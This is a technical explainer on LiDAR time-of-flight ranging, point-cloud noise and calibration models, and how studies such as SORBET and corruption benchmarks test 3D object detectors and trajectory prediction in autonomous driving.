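# LiDAR noise, calibration error and adversarial changes to point-cloud geometry in autonomous driving

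## How a LiDAR measures positions and where errors enter

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR on a self-driving car fires short infrared pulses in many directions, times the echoes and converts each echo into a 3D position. These positions, usually with a brightness value for each, form a point cloud. A neural network then finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the point cloud and draws a box around each one, and the planning software uses those boxes to steer the car.

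None of the positions is exactly right. The timing of each echo is slightly noisy, the car moves while the sensor scans, and nobody knows the sensor's mounting angle perfectly. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, have added another source of error, in which an attacker moves the points, often by equally small distances, so that the detector no longer reports a real car. Following a single point from the laser to the detector helps to tell these errors apart.

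### Time of flight

A pulse travels to a surface and back, so the distance d is the speed of light c times the delay t, halved:

d = c · t / 2

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, and the pulse has to travel to the object and back, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to about 15 cm of distance. The echo from a car 50 m away arrives after about 333 nanoseconds. A timing error of roughly 0.13 nanoseconds shifts the measured distance by 2 cm.

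Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, describes this direct timing of short pulses as the most popular of three methods. An amplitude-modulated sensor infers the delay from the phase of a continuous beam and has a shorter range. A frequency-modulated sensor infers it from the difference in frequency between outgoing and returning light and, unlike direct timing, is not disturbed by sunlight or other cars' lasers.

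*Multi-photon enhanced resolution for Superconducting Nanowire Single-Photon Detector-based Time-of-Flight lidar systems* (2025) lists five sources of timing error: jitter in the detector, the length of the laser pulse, jitter in the circuit that digitises the time, jitter in the synchronisation signal, and the stretching of the pulse in flight and at the target. Its detector is superconducting, unlike a car's photodiode, but the same breakdown applies. The contributions add as squares, so the largest one dominates. If one is 0.12 nanoseconds and the other four are 0.03 each, the total is 0.13 nanoseconds, or a range error of 2 cm, and removing all four smaller ones would reduce that error by only about 2 mm.

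The conversion circuit also measures time in finite steps. According to *Performance Bounds of Ranging Precision in SPAD-Based dToF LiDAR* (2025), modern sensors typically fire a series of pulses and collect the delays in a histogram whose bins are one step wide. Designers can then fit a curve to the peak to estimate distance more finely than the bin width allows.

Background light can cause errors much larger than jitter. Many car sensors stop timing when the detector's voltage crosses a threshold. If background light pushes the voltage across before the echo arrives, the sensor reports a point where there is no surface. Guo calculates that with a threshold of five times the background noise and a listening window of 4 microseconds, 99.977% of the triggers recorded for the faintest usable echo are correct. But a higher threshold also causes more missing points, because an echo that stays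 below it yields none. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the equation for the returning power, which falls with the square of the distance and also depends on the surface's reflectance and the angle at which the beam strikes it. A surface at 80 m returns a sixteenth of the power that it would return at 20 m. Distant, dark or steeply tilted surfaces should therefore have the worst timing and the most missing points.

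### From a range and two angles to a point

The delay gives only a distance r. To place a point, the sensor also needs the direction of the beam: the azimuth θ (the angle around the vertical axis) and the elevation φ (the angle above or below the horizontal). In the simplest form,

x = r · cos φ · cos θ
y = r · cos φ · sin θ
z = r · sin φ

The sensor maker's documentation, Ouster's *Coordinate System*, adds small terms to these formulas because each beam starts slightly off the axis of rotation.

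A range error moves the point along the laser ray, while an angle error moves it sideways by an amount that grows with distance. An angle error of 0.1° shifts the point by less than 2 cm at 10 m and by about 9 cm at 50 m. This difference in direction matters when judging which displacements could occur in a real scan.

The angle needs more correction than the formulas show. Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* (2018) describes a sensor with 32 lasers at fixed elevations between −25° and +15°, each pointing 1.4° or 4.2° to one side of the centre line. A pair of lasers fires every 2.304 microseconds while the head turns. At ten rotations per second, the head turns 0.12° between the first pair and the last. Software that ignores this rotation places the last pair's points 11 cm to the side at a range of 50 m.

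Each laser also has its own calibration. Glennie, Kusari and Facchin (2016), in *Calibration and Stability Analysis of the VLP-16 Laser Scanner*, model it with six values: a scale factor and an offset for the distance, a horizontal and a vertical angle correction, and a horizontal and a vertical offset from the sensor's origin. A 16-laser unit therefore has 96 values that may be slightly wrong. Unlike timing jitter, an error in one of these values repeats in every sweep and affects every point from that laser, so averaging over sweeps does not remove it.

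### Motion compensation

A spinning LiDAR typically takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, or one full scan of its surroundings (Chodosh, Madan and colleagues, 2024, *SMORE*), although datasets present each sweep as a snapshot. The car moves during that time, so the sensor measures points from different positions. *LiDAR point clouds correction acquired from a moving car* (2017) calculates that a sensor spinning ten times a second moves 1.38 m during a scan if the car is travelling at 50 km/h. If the car turns at 25° per second, the gap at a distance of 50 m is 2.19 m. Flash LiDARs avoid the problem by lighting the whole scene at once, but eye-safety limits on laser power keep their range short.

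Motion compensation removes most of this distortion. For each point, software looks up the sensor's position and orientation when the point was measured. It then applies a rigid transform (a rotation plus a translation) to express the point in the sensor's frame at one common instant. *NM-LIO* (2026), a method for tracking a vehicle's motion with several LiDARs, uses the time of the last point as the common instant and gets the motion up to then from accelerometers and gyroscopes. Other systems add satellite positioning or match successive scans against each other.

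The accuracy of motion compensation depends on the estimated trajectory. If the estimated speed is wrong by 1 m/s, points from opposite ends of a 100-millisecond sweep end up 10 cm out of place relative to each other. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* that someone who falsifies the trajectory, for instance by spoofing satellite signals, can therefore move the points without touching the LiDAR. They also cite a natural source of error, solar radio bursts, which can shift satellite-derived positions by as much as 50 m horizontally. A vehicle that combines several position sources can filter out an error that large, but an error of some tens of centimetres is harder to notice.

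Even with a perfect trajectory, motion compensation is correct only for objects that don't move. Chodosh and colleagues show a passing car that the beams caught at both the start and the end of a sweep, so that the driver's window appears twice. They write that essentially all driving datasets still contain this kind of distortion. They also point out that after compensation, a straight line from the sensor's common origin to a point is no longer the path that the laser took. Checking whether a displaced point still lies on the ray that produced it therefore requires the time of the measurement and the sensor's position at that time. The points in KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings, are already compensated, so an experiment that uses the ready-made point clouds starts after this step.

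### Extrinsic calibration

The points must also end up in the vehicle's coordinates. Extrinsic calibration is the estimated position and orientation of the sensor relative to the vehicle or to another sensor, and software applies it to every point as

p′ = R · p + t

where R is a rotation (three angles) and t a translation (three distances). The maker supplies part of this. For one sensor, Ouster's documentation gives a half-turn and a rise of 38.195 mm between the frame of the laser measurements and the base of the housing. The rest depends on the mount, and somebody has to measure it.

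An error in the translation t moves every point by the same amount. An error in the rotation R moves distant points further. Half a degree of yaw shifts a car at 20 m by 17 cm and a car at 60 m by 52 cm. *FlowCalib* (2026) uses this pattern to detect a misaligned LiDAR. As the vehicle drives towards a static object, the error shrinks, so the object's apparent position drifts.

Calibration errors can also affect motion compensation. *NM-LIO* applies the mounting transform before the motion correction, so a wrong mounting angle makes the motion correction inaccurate too. A vehicle with cameras needs another transform between camera and LiDAR, and an error in it pairs points with the wrong pixels.

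### Detectors and how evaluators score them

A detector takes a point cloud and returns 3D boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A KITTI point cloud has 100,000 to 120,000 points, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024). The points have no natural order, and detectors differ mainly in how they organise them.

A voxel detector divides space into small 3D cells and summarises the points in each cell. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, lists average height, brightness and point density as typical summaries. A pillar detector uses columns that run the full height of the scene, which gives a flat map from above that a fast image network can process; PointPillars is the usual example. A range-view detector keeps the sensor's own layout, an image with one row per laser,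 one column per step of azimuth and a distance in each pixel. Other detectors, such as PointRCNN, work on the individual points.

The effect of a small displacement depends on the representation. A point that moves 2 cm usually stays in its voxel and slightly changes that voxel's summary, but a point near the boundary can cross into the next voxel and leave the first one empty. In a range image, moving a point along the ray changes the pixel's value, while moving it across the ray can put it in a different pixel.

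Sensor fusion combines LiDAR with cameras or other sensors in one model. In the designs that Guesmi and Shafique describe, separate networks process the images and the point cloud, and either another network or a set of fixed rules merges the results. The hope is that at least one sensor is reliable at any moment. This matters for geometry-only perturbations, which change point positions but not brightness values or camera images, so the camera still records a car whose LiDAR points have been moved.

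Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with annotated ones. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Pham and colleagues use the customary thresholds, under which a box counts as a detection if its IoU is at least 0.7 for cars or 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

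If a car is 4 m long and 1.8 m wide and the predicted box is exactly the right size, the IoU falls below the 0.7 threshold when the box is about 71 cm too far forward or 32 cm too far to the side. For a pedestrian 60 cm wide, a sideways error of just over 20 cm is enough to miss the 0.5 threshold. A sideways error of 2 cm leaves the car's IoU at 0.98. So if moving points by 2 cm makes a car disappear from the results, the network must have amplified the shift, unless the box was already close to the threshold.

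Average precision (AP) summarizes many such comparisons in one number. The evaluator sorts all predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each place in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages the precision over a set of recall levels; one common version uses eleven, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The mean of AP over object classes is called mAP. AP falls both when the detector misses objects and when it reports objects that are not there, so a drop does not show which happened. A drop in AP also differs from the share of objects lost, so a reader comparing two studies should check which figure each one reports.

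### Three kinds of threat model

A threat model is a statement of what can go wrong or who may attack, with what knowledge, by what means and within what limits. Work on LiDAR error uses three kinds of threat model, though not always explicitly.

One kind of error model covers ordinary variation, in which the points fluctuate, typically by centimetres, while the sensor works within its specification. Pham and colleagues restrict their tests to this case and distinguish it from hardware failure and attack. A second kind covers faults, such as a mount that a car wash has knocked out of line. The third assumes an adversary who chooses the error. This kind of model must include whether the attacker has access to the detector's internals (white-box) or at most to its outputs (black-box), because access to the internals lets the attacker compute the most damaging direction to move each point. It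 must also include a perturbation budget, which limits how far points may move or how many the attacker may add or remove.

The physics does not determine the boundaries between noise, calibration error and attacks. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) sorts sensor faults into seven classes, including mounting issues, security attacks and crosstalk, which is interference from other vehicles' sensors. Crosstalk differs from a laser attack, according to the paper, in that it is accidental. The paper also assigns mounting issues and attacks to the same safety document, the 2020 form of ISO PAS 21448, which deals with the limits of a system in which no electronic part has failed.

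Suppose all the points on a car 50 m ahead lie 10 cm too far to the left, an angular error of 0.11°. The cause could be the error that remains after careful calibration, a bracket that is starting to come loose, or a trajectory distorted by spoofed satellite signals. The detector receives the same input in all three cases, but they call for different tests.

To test ordinary variation, a tester draws many random errors from the sensor's specification and measures how often detection fails. A single miss may be tolerable, since the random part of the error changes in the next sweep and the detector may well find the car again. The error from a loose bracket persists from sweep to sweep, so the tester increases the misalignment step by step, records where detection starts to degrade and checks whether a monitor raises an alarm before that point.

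A low average failure rate does not show that a system is safe from an attacker, who looks for the rare displacement that causes a failure. The tester has to search for the worst case within a limit on the allowed displacements, and justify that limit by naming the means of attack. For example, an attacker who can only falsify the trajectory controls six pose parameters for each slice of the sweep, and all the points in a slice move together. A test that let every point move 10 cm in its own direction would greatly overstate what this attacker can do.

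## Modelling range noise and missing returns

To simulate range errors from a sensor's specification, a tester has to turn a figure such as "2 cm" into a rule for moving points. The rule has to set the size and direction of the errors, whether neighbouring points share them, and when a pulse yields no point or a false one. Depending on the rule, the same 2 cm can leave a car's measured position almost unchanged or shift all of the car's points by 2 cm.

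### Reading the specification

Suppose a sensor measures the distance to a wall exactly 50 m away a thousand times, and the readings average 50.02 m with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The 2 cm is a bias, which a data sheet should list as accuracy. The 1 cm is scatter, or precision. A single reading is then

measured range = r + b + ε

where r is the true distance, b the bias and ε a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging many readings removes ε but leaves b.

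Pham and colleagues took the limits for SORBET, their framework for testing detectors against small sensor errors, from documents of this kind. They report a range accuracy of 3 cm for the Ouster OS2, with a precision that varies with distance, and 5 cm for the Velodyne HDL-64E, the sensor used for the KITTI recordings. The KITTI paper, however, gives 2 cm for the Velodyne. Pham and colleagues chose 2 cm, arguing that if small errors disturb a detector, larger ones will disturb it more. That choice is reasonable for showing that a detector is sensitive, but not for showing that it is safe, because a detector that passes at 2 cm may still fail at 5 cm.

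They also used an accuracy figure, which strictly describes bias, to limit the random shifts of individual points. The "2 cm" may be either a hard limit or a standard deviation. If it is the standard deviation of a Gaussian error, 32% of the points move more than 2 cm, and in a cloud of 100,000 points about 270 move more than 6 cm. Before using a data-sheet figure, a tester should find out which of these it is, and at what distance and on what kind of surface the maker measured it.

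A recorded scan already contains noise from the sensor that captured it. If that noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the tester adds independent noise of another 2 cm, the total is about 2.8 cm, because the variances add. Tests that add noise to KITTI scans therefore simulate a somewhat noisier sensor than one with only the added noise.

### Distribution, distance and reflectance

The usual distributions for ε are uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian. With equal standard deviations, they differ mostly in how often they produce large errors. A uniform error never exceeds 1.73 standard deviations. A Gaussian error exceeds three standard deviations in 0.27% of cases and a Laplacian error in 1.4%, or about 270 and 1,440 points in a cloud of 100,000. The choice of distribution matters most for software that fits a box around the outermost points of a cluster.

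Real scans also contain occasional errors much larger than jitter, for example when a beam clips the edge of a car and part of the light comes back from the wall behind it. Lin and Song (2026), in *Spatial Foundry*, a dataset of simulated indoor scans, cover both cases with a mixture:

ε ~ (1 − η) · D_local(r) + η · D_outlier(r)

A point receives a large error with probability η and an ordinary small error otherwise. Both error distributions depend on the range r. The same form would suit a road scene, but the parameter values would have to come from outdoor measurements.

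Distance matters more outdoors, because echo power falls with its square. In a sensor that times the moment when the signal crosses a threshold, jitter grows roughly in proportion as the echo weakens relative to the electrical noise. A simple model is

σ² = σ₀² + (k · r² / ρ)²

where σ₀ is the jitter that does not depend on the echo, ρ is the surface's reflectance and k is a constant that the tester fits to recordings of stationary targets. Suppose σ₀ is 1 cm and the second term contributes 0.2 cm for a pale car at 20 m. At 80 m the second term is 3.2 cm and the total 3.4 cm. A dark car with a quarter of the reflectance reaches the same total at 40 m. A test that applies 2 cm everywhere would be too harsh on this sensor at 20 m and too lenient at 80 m, where a car also has far fewer points.

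### Keeping the error on the ray

Range noise moves a point only along its ray. With the origin at the sensor's position when it measured the point, the displaced point is

p′ = p + ε · p / |p|

Many tests add independent random noise to x, y and z, which produces mostly points that the sensor could not have returned. If a point 50 m away moves 2 cm upwards, its elevation angle changes by 0.023°, and the sensor has no laser at the new angle. A laser's angle can be slightly wrong, but that error affects every point from that laser.

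The shortcut also changes the shape of surfaces. If a sensor is 1.8 m above a flat road, its beam meets the road 20 m ahead at a shallow angle. A range error of 2 cm therefore moves the point mostly along the road and changes its height by only 1.8 mm. Jitter of 2 cm in z would make the road about eleven times rougher than this. Jitter with a standard deviation of 2 cm on each axis also gives a typical total displacement of 3.5 cm, not 2 cm.

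In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) added noise along the ray to whole scenes to represent strong sunlight, limited ranging accuracy and vibration. They jittered the x, y and z coordinates of points on individual objects to represent rough surfaces and dark paint. But rough surfaces and dark paint also displace points by changing the measured range, so the noise on objects should follow the ray too.

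### Independent and shared errors

If a car has 100 points on it and each point has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the errors largely cancel, and their mean has a standard deviation of 2 / √100 = 0.2 cm. If all 100 points instead share a bias of 2 cm, the car's measured position shifts by the full 2 cm.

Real errors lie between these cases. Suppose the 100 points come from five lasers, 20 from each, and each laser has a constant offset that varies between lasers with a standard deviation of 2 cm. There are then only five independent errors, and their mean has a standard deviation of 0.9 cm. Dark paint can also produce a shared error. It reflects a weaker pulse, which crosses the detection threshold later than a strong one, so every point on a dark car appears slightly too far away unless the maker corrects for this.

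To combine independent and shared range errors, a tester can draw one error per point, one per laser and one per sensor, and add them. The per-point error should change in every sweep, while the other two should stay fixed. Averaging over ten sweeps then reduces the independent error in the example from 2 mm to 0.6 mm but leaves a shared bias at 2 cm. Errors in the sensor's mounting also affect every point, but they shift or rotate the whole point cloud rather than changing the measured ranges.

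Among 100 independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the largest in one direction is typically about 5 cm. A program that places the back of a car at the nearest measured point would therefore be wrong by about 5 cm, even though the mean error is only about 2 mm.

### Missing and false returns

The simplest way to model missing returns is to delete points at random. A better rule makes the loss depend on distance. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, approximate fog, rain and snow by letting a point at distance d survive with probability

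P(d) = e^(−αd)

With α = 0.01 per metre, 61% of the points survive at 50 m and 37% at 100 m. Weather simulations also add false points near the sensor to represent light scattered back by droplets or flakes. Two detailed snow simulations from earlier work averaged 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud, far too long for a moving car.

The pattern of missing points matters more than their number. When Li and colleagues deleted a third of all points at random, AP for cars fell by an average of 2.2 percentage points across eight detectors. Deleting at most a quarter of the points, but in clumps, lowered it by 5.2 percentage points. Random deletion thins a car out but keeps its outline, while deleting a clump can remove a corner or most of a distant car. Removing a single clump of 20 points from every object lowered AP by 6.0 percentage points, though a distant car may have had fewer than 20 points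 to begin with. Two of the eight corruption types simulated in *Robo3D* (2023), missing beams and incomplete echoes, also remove related points together.

Dark paint reduces the number of returns from the whole car. Pham and colleagues modelled a change from white to black by removing 60% of an object's points, and the opposite change by adding 67%, citing an earlier measurement by Sequeira and colleagues. These figures are inconsistent, because reversing a 60% loss takes a 150% increase, while a 67% increase reverses a 40% loss. If the original measurement was that a black surface keeps 60% of the points, the test should have removed 40% of them instead of 60%.

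The first thing to check in a model of false returns is their rate. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) adds 0.1%, 5% or 50% extra points, spread evenly through the 3D space. Guo's calculation for a sensor with a high detection threshold implied that 0.023% of triggers were false even for the faintest usable echo. The mildest setting is about four times that rate, and the harshest is about two thousand times.

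Simulating noise by adding points evenly through space is unrealistic, because the added points often end up behind walls and all the true points remain. When background light triggers a sensor before the true echo arrives, the false point lies on the ray between the sensor and the real surface, and it replaces the true point. A more realistic simulation would select a few rays at random and shorten each one by a random amount.

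### What SORBET found

In SORBET, Pham and colleagues applied fifteen small perturbations, one at a time, to each of 3,769 KITTI scans. They ran the perturbed scans through PointPillars, PointRCNN, Voxel R-CNN, TED (a 2023 model that ranked highly on KITTI) and the detector in version 5.5 of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars.

The position errors shifted a point by at most 2 cm, combined across the x, y and z coordinates, and were not applied along the laser ray. Some runs perturbed the whole cloud and others only the points on annotated objects. In a third version, all the selected points on an object moved in the same direction, to imitate calibration and viewing-angle errors. The paper also describes the uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian distributions as ways of selecting which points to shift, so a difference in results between distributions may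 partly reflect how many points moved.

The table gives the change in the number of detected obstacles, as a percentage of the number without perturbation. Ranges cover the three distributions.

| Detector | Shifts across the whole cloud | Shifts on objects only | Same-direction shifts on objects | 60% of object points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 6.0–9.6% | 0–3.2% | 2.0–3.4% | 20.8% |
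| PointRCNN | 13.7–17.5% | 0.2–10.8% | 9.2–11.7% | 23.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 4.9–6.4% | 0–4.5% | 4.2–5.9% | 15.0% |
| TED | 0–3.1% | 0–2.0% | 1.8–2.0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.4–6.8% | 3.8–4.0% | 4.1% | 20.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, the largest change was 17.5% from random shifts under 2 cm and 23.5% from "larger and more targeted" perturbations. Both figures are for PointRCNN. The 23.5% change came from deleting 60% of each object's points, so it doesn't show the effect of a larger range error.

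Uniform shifts on objects changed no detections in PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN or TED, while Gaussian shifts with the same limit changed hundreds. Pham and colleagues suggest that the uniform shifts had no effect because the detectors' boxes were already inaccurate and because points outside the objects matter too. Both reasons would apply equally to the Gaussian shifts, so it seems more likely that the uniform version moved fewer points or moved them less.

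SORBET also removed one point in 10,000, a rate taken from a sensor manual. Pham and colleagues call this perturbation "false positive", although it only deletes points. An object lost at most one or two points, yet Apollo's obstacle count changed by 2.5%. They attribute this to a filter in Apollo that adds up the confidence of all points in a region and discards the region if the sum is too low. Chance may account for some of the change. For two detectors, Apollo and PointRCNN, they report the median of five runs on identical input, and PointRCNN's count varied by only four to seven obstacles between runs.

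### What a changed count shows

The count can change even when accuracy barely does. Before any perturbation, the average IoU was between 0.7 and 0.8, so many boxes were already close to the 0.7 threshold for cars. If a network passed on a 2 cm error without amplifying it, such a box could fall below the threshold with almost no effect on where the car should steer.

Random errors can also move a box across the threshold so that a previously missed car counts as detected. The count leaves out false detections and confidence scores, both of which affect AP.

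The AP figures from Li and colleagues suggest how large the difference is. They moved every point along its ray by up to 4 cm, twice SORBET's limit, and AP for cars fell by an average of only 0.46 points across eight detectors. PointRCNN was one of the eight, and if no other detector improved, its AP fell by at most 3.7 points. SORBET's 17.5% for the same detector also includes pedestrians and cyclists, which may explain part of the gap, but it can't be read as a 17.5% loss of accuracy.

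SORBET's box positions are better evidence of a problem. Shifts of at most 2 cm across the whole cloud moved 14–19% of PointRCNN's boxes by more than 10 cm, along with 2–5% of PointPillars' boxes and at most 1.7% of TED's. For those objects, the network amplified the error at least fivefold. The figure for Apollo was about 16%, but removing one point in 10,000 was enough to move 12.5% of its boxes that far, so the shifts may have added little.

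When the Gaussian shifts on an object all pointed the same way instead of varying independently, the share of boxes that moved more than 10 cm rose from 2.3% to 5.3% for PointPillars and from 14.8% to 21.1% for PointRCNN. The number of changed detections fell slightly for both, so that count alone would make the shared error look milder. Errors that grow with distance moved 1,204 boxes for PointPillars, compared with 409 when uniform shifts affected the whole cloud.

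### Effects on trajectory prediction

A self-driving car uses the boxes from several successive sweeps to predict where other vehicles will go. Pham and colleagues tested this step by adding the box errors they had measured in Apollo to the correct positions of vehicles and pedestrians. They then ran the prediction model Trajectron++ on 150 scenes from nuScenes, and Apollo's own predictor in a simulator with one other vehicle.

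Trajectron++ mostly passed the errors on without amplifying them. In the average case, an error in every frame changed the predicted path by less than 10 cm, and an error in every third frame changed it by less than 16 cm. Intermittent errors do more harm because they look like sudden movements. In the worst 1% of cases with intermittent errors, the average deviation reached about twice the original error, and the deviation at the end of the path reached about 2.5 times the original error.

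A missed update was far worse. Replacing one position with the position from the previous frame changed the predicted path by an average of 1.8 m in x and 1 m in y. A moving car then seems to stop for one frame, which distorts the estimate of its speed. For this predictor, a detector that briefly loses a car is more dangerous than one that misplaces it by a few centimetres.

The results for Apollo are harder to trust. An error that stays the same in every frame leaves the other car's apparent speed and heading unchanged, so the predicted path should shift by exactly the size of the error, as it did in Trajectron++. In Apollo, a constant error of 6 cm in x and 2 cm in y changed the predicted path by an average of 11.3 m along the direction of travel, while a much larger constant error of 5.9 m in x and 3.2 m in y changed it by only 0.2 m. Because the simulator was unstable, Pham and colleagues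 repeated each simulation twenty times and discarded runs that did not fit a common profile. Even so, the pattern looks more like a timing problem in the simulation than an effect of the position error. They also note that a wrong prediction need not lead to a wrong manoeuvre, since Apollo constantly revises its predictions and plans.

### Do the corruption suites match a specification?

SORBET's limit is small compared with those in the corruption suites, which test detectors against simulated faults and bad weather. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) built an early suite, with 27 types of corruption for LiDAR and cameras, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*. They found that motion-related corruptions did the most damage and that models combining LiDAR with cameras were more robust. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tested five such fusion models against ten types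 of corruption and found that robustness depended on both the corruption and the fusion method.

Suites like these grade corruption by severity level, which has to be converted into centimetres for comparison with a data sheet. Li and colleagues publish the conversion for their suite, which covers 25 types of corruption on KITTI. The table shows the noise they added at each level and, after the colon, the average loss of AP for cars in percentage points.

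| Level | Along the ray, uniform | Along the ray, Gaussian (standard deviation) | Objects in x, y, z, uniform | Objects in x, y, z, Gaussian (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4 cm: 0.5 | 4 cm: 1.7 | ±2 cm: 0.6 | 2 cm: 1.5 |
| 2 | ±8 cm: 2.5 | 6 cm: 4.4 | ±4 cm: 2.0 | 3 cm: 4.3 |
| 3 | ±12 cm: 6.3 | 8 cm: 8.8 | ±6 cm: 5.8 | 4 cm: 9.1 |
| 4 | ±16 cm: 11.6 | 10 cm: 13.7 | ±8 cm: 12.6 | 5 cm: 17.5 |
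| 5 | ±20 cm: 18.2 | 12 cm: 19.7 | ±10 cm: 23.7 | 6 cm: 29.7 |

Only the mildest noise along the ray is close to the specification of the sensor that recorded KITTI. A uniform error of ±4 cm has a standard deviation of 2.3 cm, near the 2 cm in the KITTI paper. A Gaussian error of 4 cm is twice the KITTI figure but still below the 5 cm that Pham and colleagues found in the manual. From level 3 upwards, both kinds of noise exceed 5 cm. According to Pham and colleagues, sensor documentation mentions errors of up to 10 cm, but as an upper limit rather than the typical error. The average losses over all levels, 7.8 points for uniform and 9.7 for Gaussian noise, therefore apply more to a faulty sensor than to a normal one. At realistic noise levels, the loss for cars is between half a point and two points.

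Pedestrian detection fared much worse. Averaged over all five noise levels, noise along the ray lowered AP by 30 points with the uniform distribution and 37 with the Gaussian, from a baseline of only 49 to 61. A pedestrian is narrower than a car and has fewer points, so the same noise blurs more of the shape. These averages include the unrealistic levels, so they don't show the effect of 2 cm of noise, but they are reason enough to test pedestrians separately.

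For cars, jitter in x, y and z appears to do more damage than noise along the ray. At level 5, uniform jitter gives a typical total displacement of 10 cm and a loss of 23.7 points, while uniform noise along the ray gives 11.5 cm and a loss of 18.2 points. For pedestrians the order reverses, with an average loss of 4 points from uniform jitter and 30 from uniform noise along the ray. However, the jitter affected only the LiDAR points on objects, while the ray noise also affected the ground and background, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise's direction. An experiment could isolate it by applying both types of noise to the same LiDAR points.

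Li and colleagues also conclude that voxel-based detectors generally withstand noise better than the point-based PointRCNN, perhaps because a voxel averages out small displacements. Their figures support this for jitter on objects. But for uniform noise along the ray, PointRCNN lost 8.3 points, while three of the six pure voxel detectors lost more than 9. The two most robust detectors, VoTr-SSD and VoTr-TSD, lost about 4, so the use of voxels cannot fully explain the differences.

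The error breakdown supports the point about thresholds. Under Gaussian noise along the ray, the share of predicted boxes that overlapped an object of the right class but did not count as correct rose from 9.8% to 14.5%, while the share that touched no object fell from 46% to 42%. The noise seems to have displaced boxes more often than it produced detections of nonexistent cars.

### From recorded scans to a moving car

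All these tests use recorded scans or simulated traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues instead perturbed the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself past parked cars on a public street at 20 km/h. They assembled 31 LiDAR perturbations, most of them from the suite by Dong and colleagues and from *MultiCorrupt*, each at three severity levels. The car carried three Velodyne sensors. The car's software detected obstacles without a neural network, by grouping nearby points and drawing a box around each group.

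They first ran the perturbations on a recording of 640 point clouds and measured retention, the share of the original detections that remained. They then excluded perturbations that took longer than 200 milliseconds to compute and tested the rest on the road, starting at the highest level and lowering it after a failure.

Detection retention was a poor guide to how well the car drove. Randomly thinning the cloud cut retention to 65% at the worst level, yet the car completed the route. Impulse noise, which displaces a few points by a large amount, never reduced retention below 94%, but the car failed at all three levels, twice by collision. Gaussian noise across the whole cloud caused failures at the two higher levels. Uniform noise applied only to other road users left at least 94% of detections, with position errors of at most 6 cm, but led to a collision every time.

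Across all LiDAR perturbations, the correlation between lost detections and failures on the road was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.61). The correlation between position error and failures was 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed parked vehicles briefly disappearing and reappearing between frames, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. This fits the Trajectron++ result, in which one missed update did more harm than a steady error. Retention also does not count false obstacles. Scattered points can form new clusters, and the vehicle may hit a real object while swerving to avoid one.

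Computing time may have contributed to the collisions. Applying the uniform noise to other road users took 115 milliseconds per cloud on average, during which the car travels about 64 cm. But cutting out regions of the cloud took just as long, and the car still completed the route, so delay alone doesn't explain the collisions.

The study covers one car and one street. Its 119 test drives are spread over dozens of camera and LiDAR settings, so most outcomes seem to come from a single run. The noise levels follow the suites' severity scales rather than a sensor's data sheet, so the collisions don't show that an ordinary 2 cm error is dangerous. But they suggest that even with a realistic noise model, a tester can't infer safe driving from a small loss of detections, and should also record how often each obstacle disappears from one sweep to the next.

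## Modelling calibration and timing errors

Range noise moves each point separately along its ray. If the software has the wrong mounting angle for the sensor, all the points move together, so a car keeps its shape but appears in the wrong place. Wrong timestamps have a similar effect when the vehicle is moving. These errors need a different model from range noise, and at ordinary driving distances they can be much larger.

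### The error as a rigid transform

The difference between the sensor's assumed pose and its actual pose is itself a rigid transform. If p is the correct position of a point, the software reports

p′ = Rₑ · p + tₑ

where Rₑ is a small rotation (roll, pitch and yaw) and tₑ a small translation, six numbers in all. With x pointing forward, y left and z up, and with angles in radians, the displacement of a point at (x, y, z) is approximately

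Δx = −yaw · y + pitch · z + tx
Δy = yaw · x − roll · z + ty
Δz = −pitch · x + roll · y + tz

At 50 m, this approximation is wrong by less than 1 cm for a 1° rotation but by about 3 m for a 20° rotation, so larger rotations need the full matrix. In *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Xia, Fadadu and colleagues (2024) use the same small-angle form in their work for the self-driving company Aurora. They ignore the translation because they expect mounts to shift by only a few millimetres, which is little compared with the sensor's noise.

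For an object straight ahead, a yaw error shifts its points sideways by the range times the angle in radians. An error of half a degree (0.0087 radians) moves a point by 9 cm at 10 m, 44 cm at 50 m and 87 cm at 100 m. Beyond about 2.3 m, the shift is larger than range noise of 2 cm. Averaging over a car's points also removes most of the noise but does not reduce the shift.

A pitch error of the same size raises or lowers the car by 44 cm instead. A roll error barely moves objects straight ahead, but it raises the road on one side of the vehicle and lowers it on the other.

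### What the shift does to a box

Suppose a detector draws a perfect box around the points of a car that is 1.8 m wide and 50 m away. A yaw error of 0.5° shifts the box 44 cm sideways. It then shares 1.36 m of width with the true box, and together the two cover 2.24 m, so the IoU is 1.36 / 2.24 = 0.61. That is below KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars, so the evaluator counts a missed car and a false detection, although the detector made no mistake.

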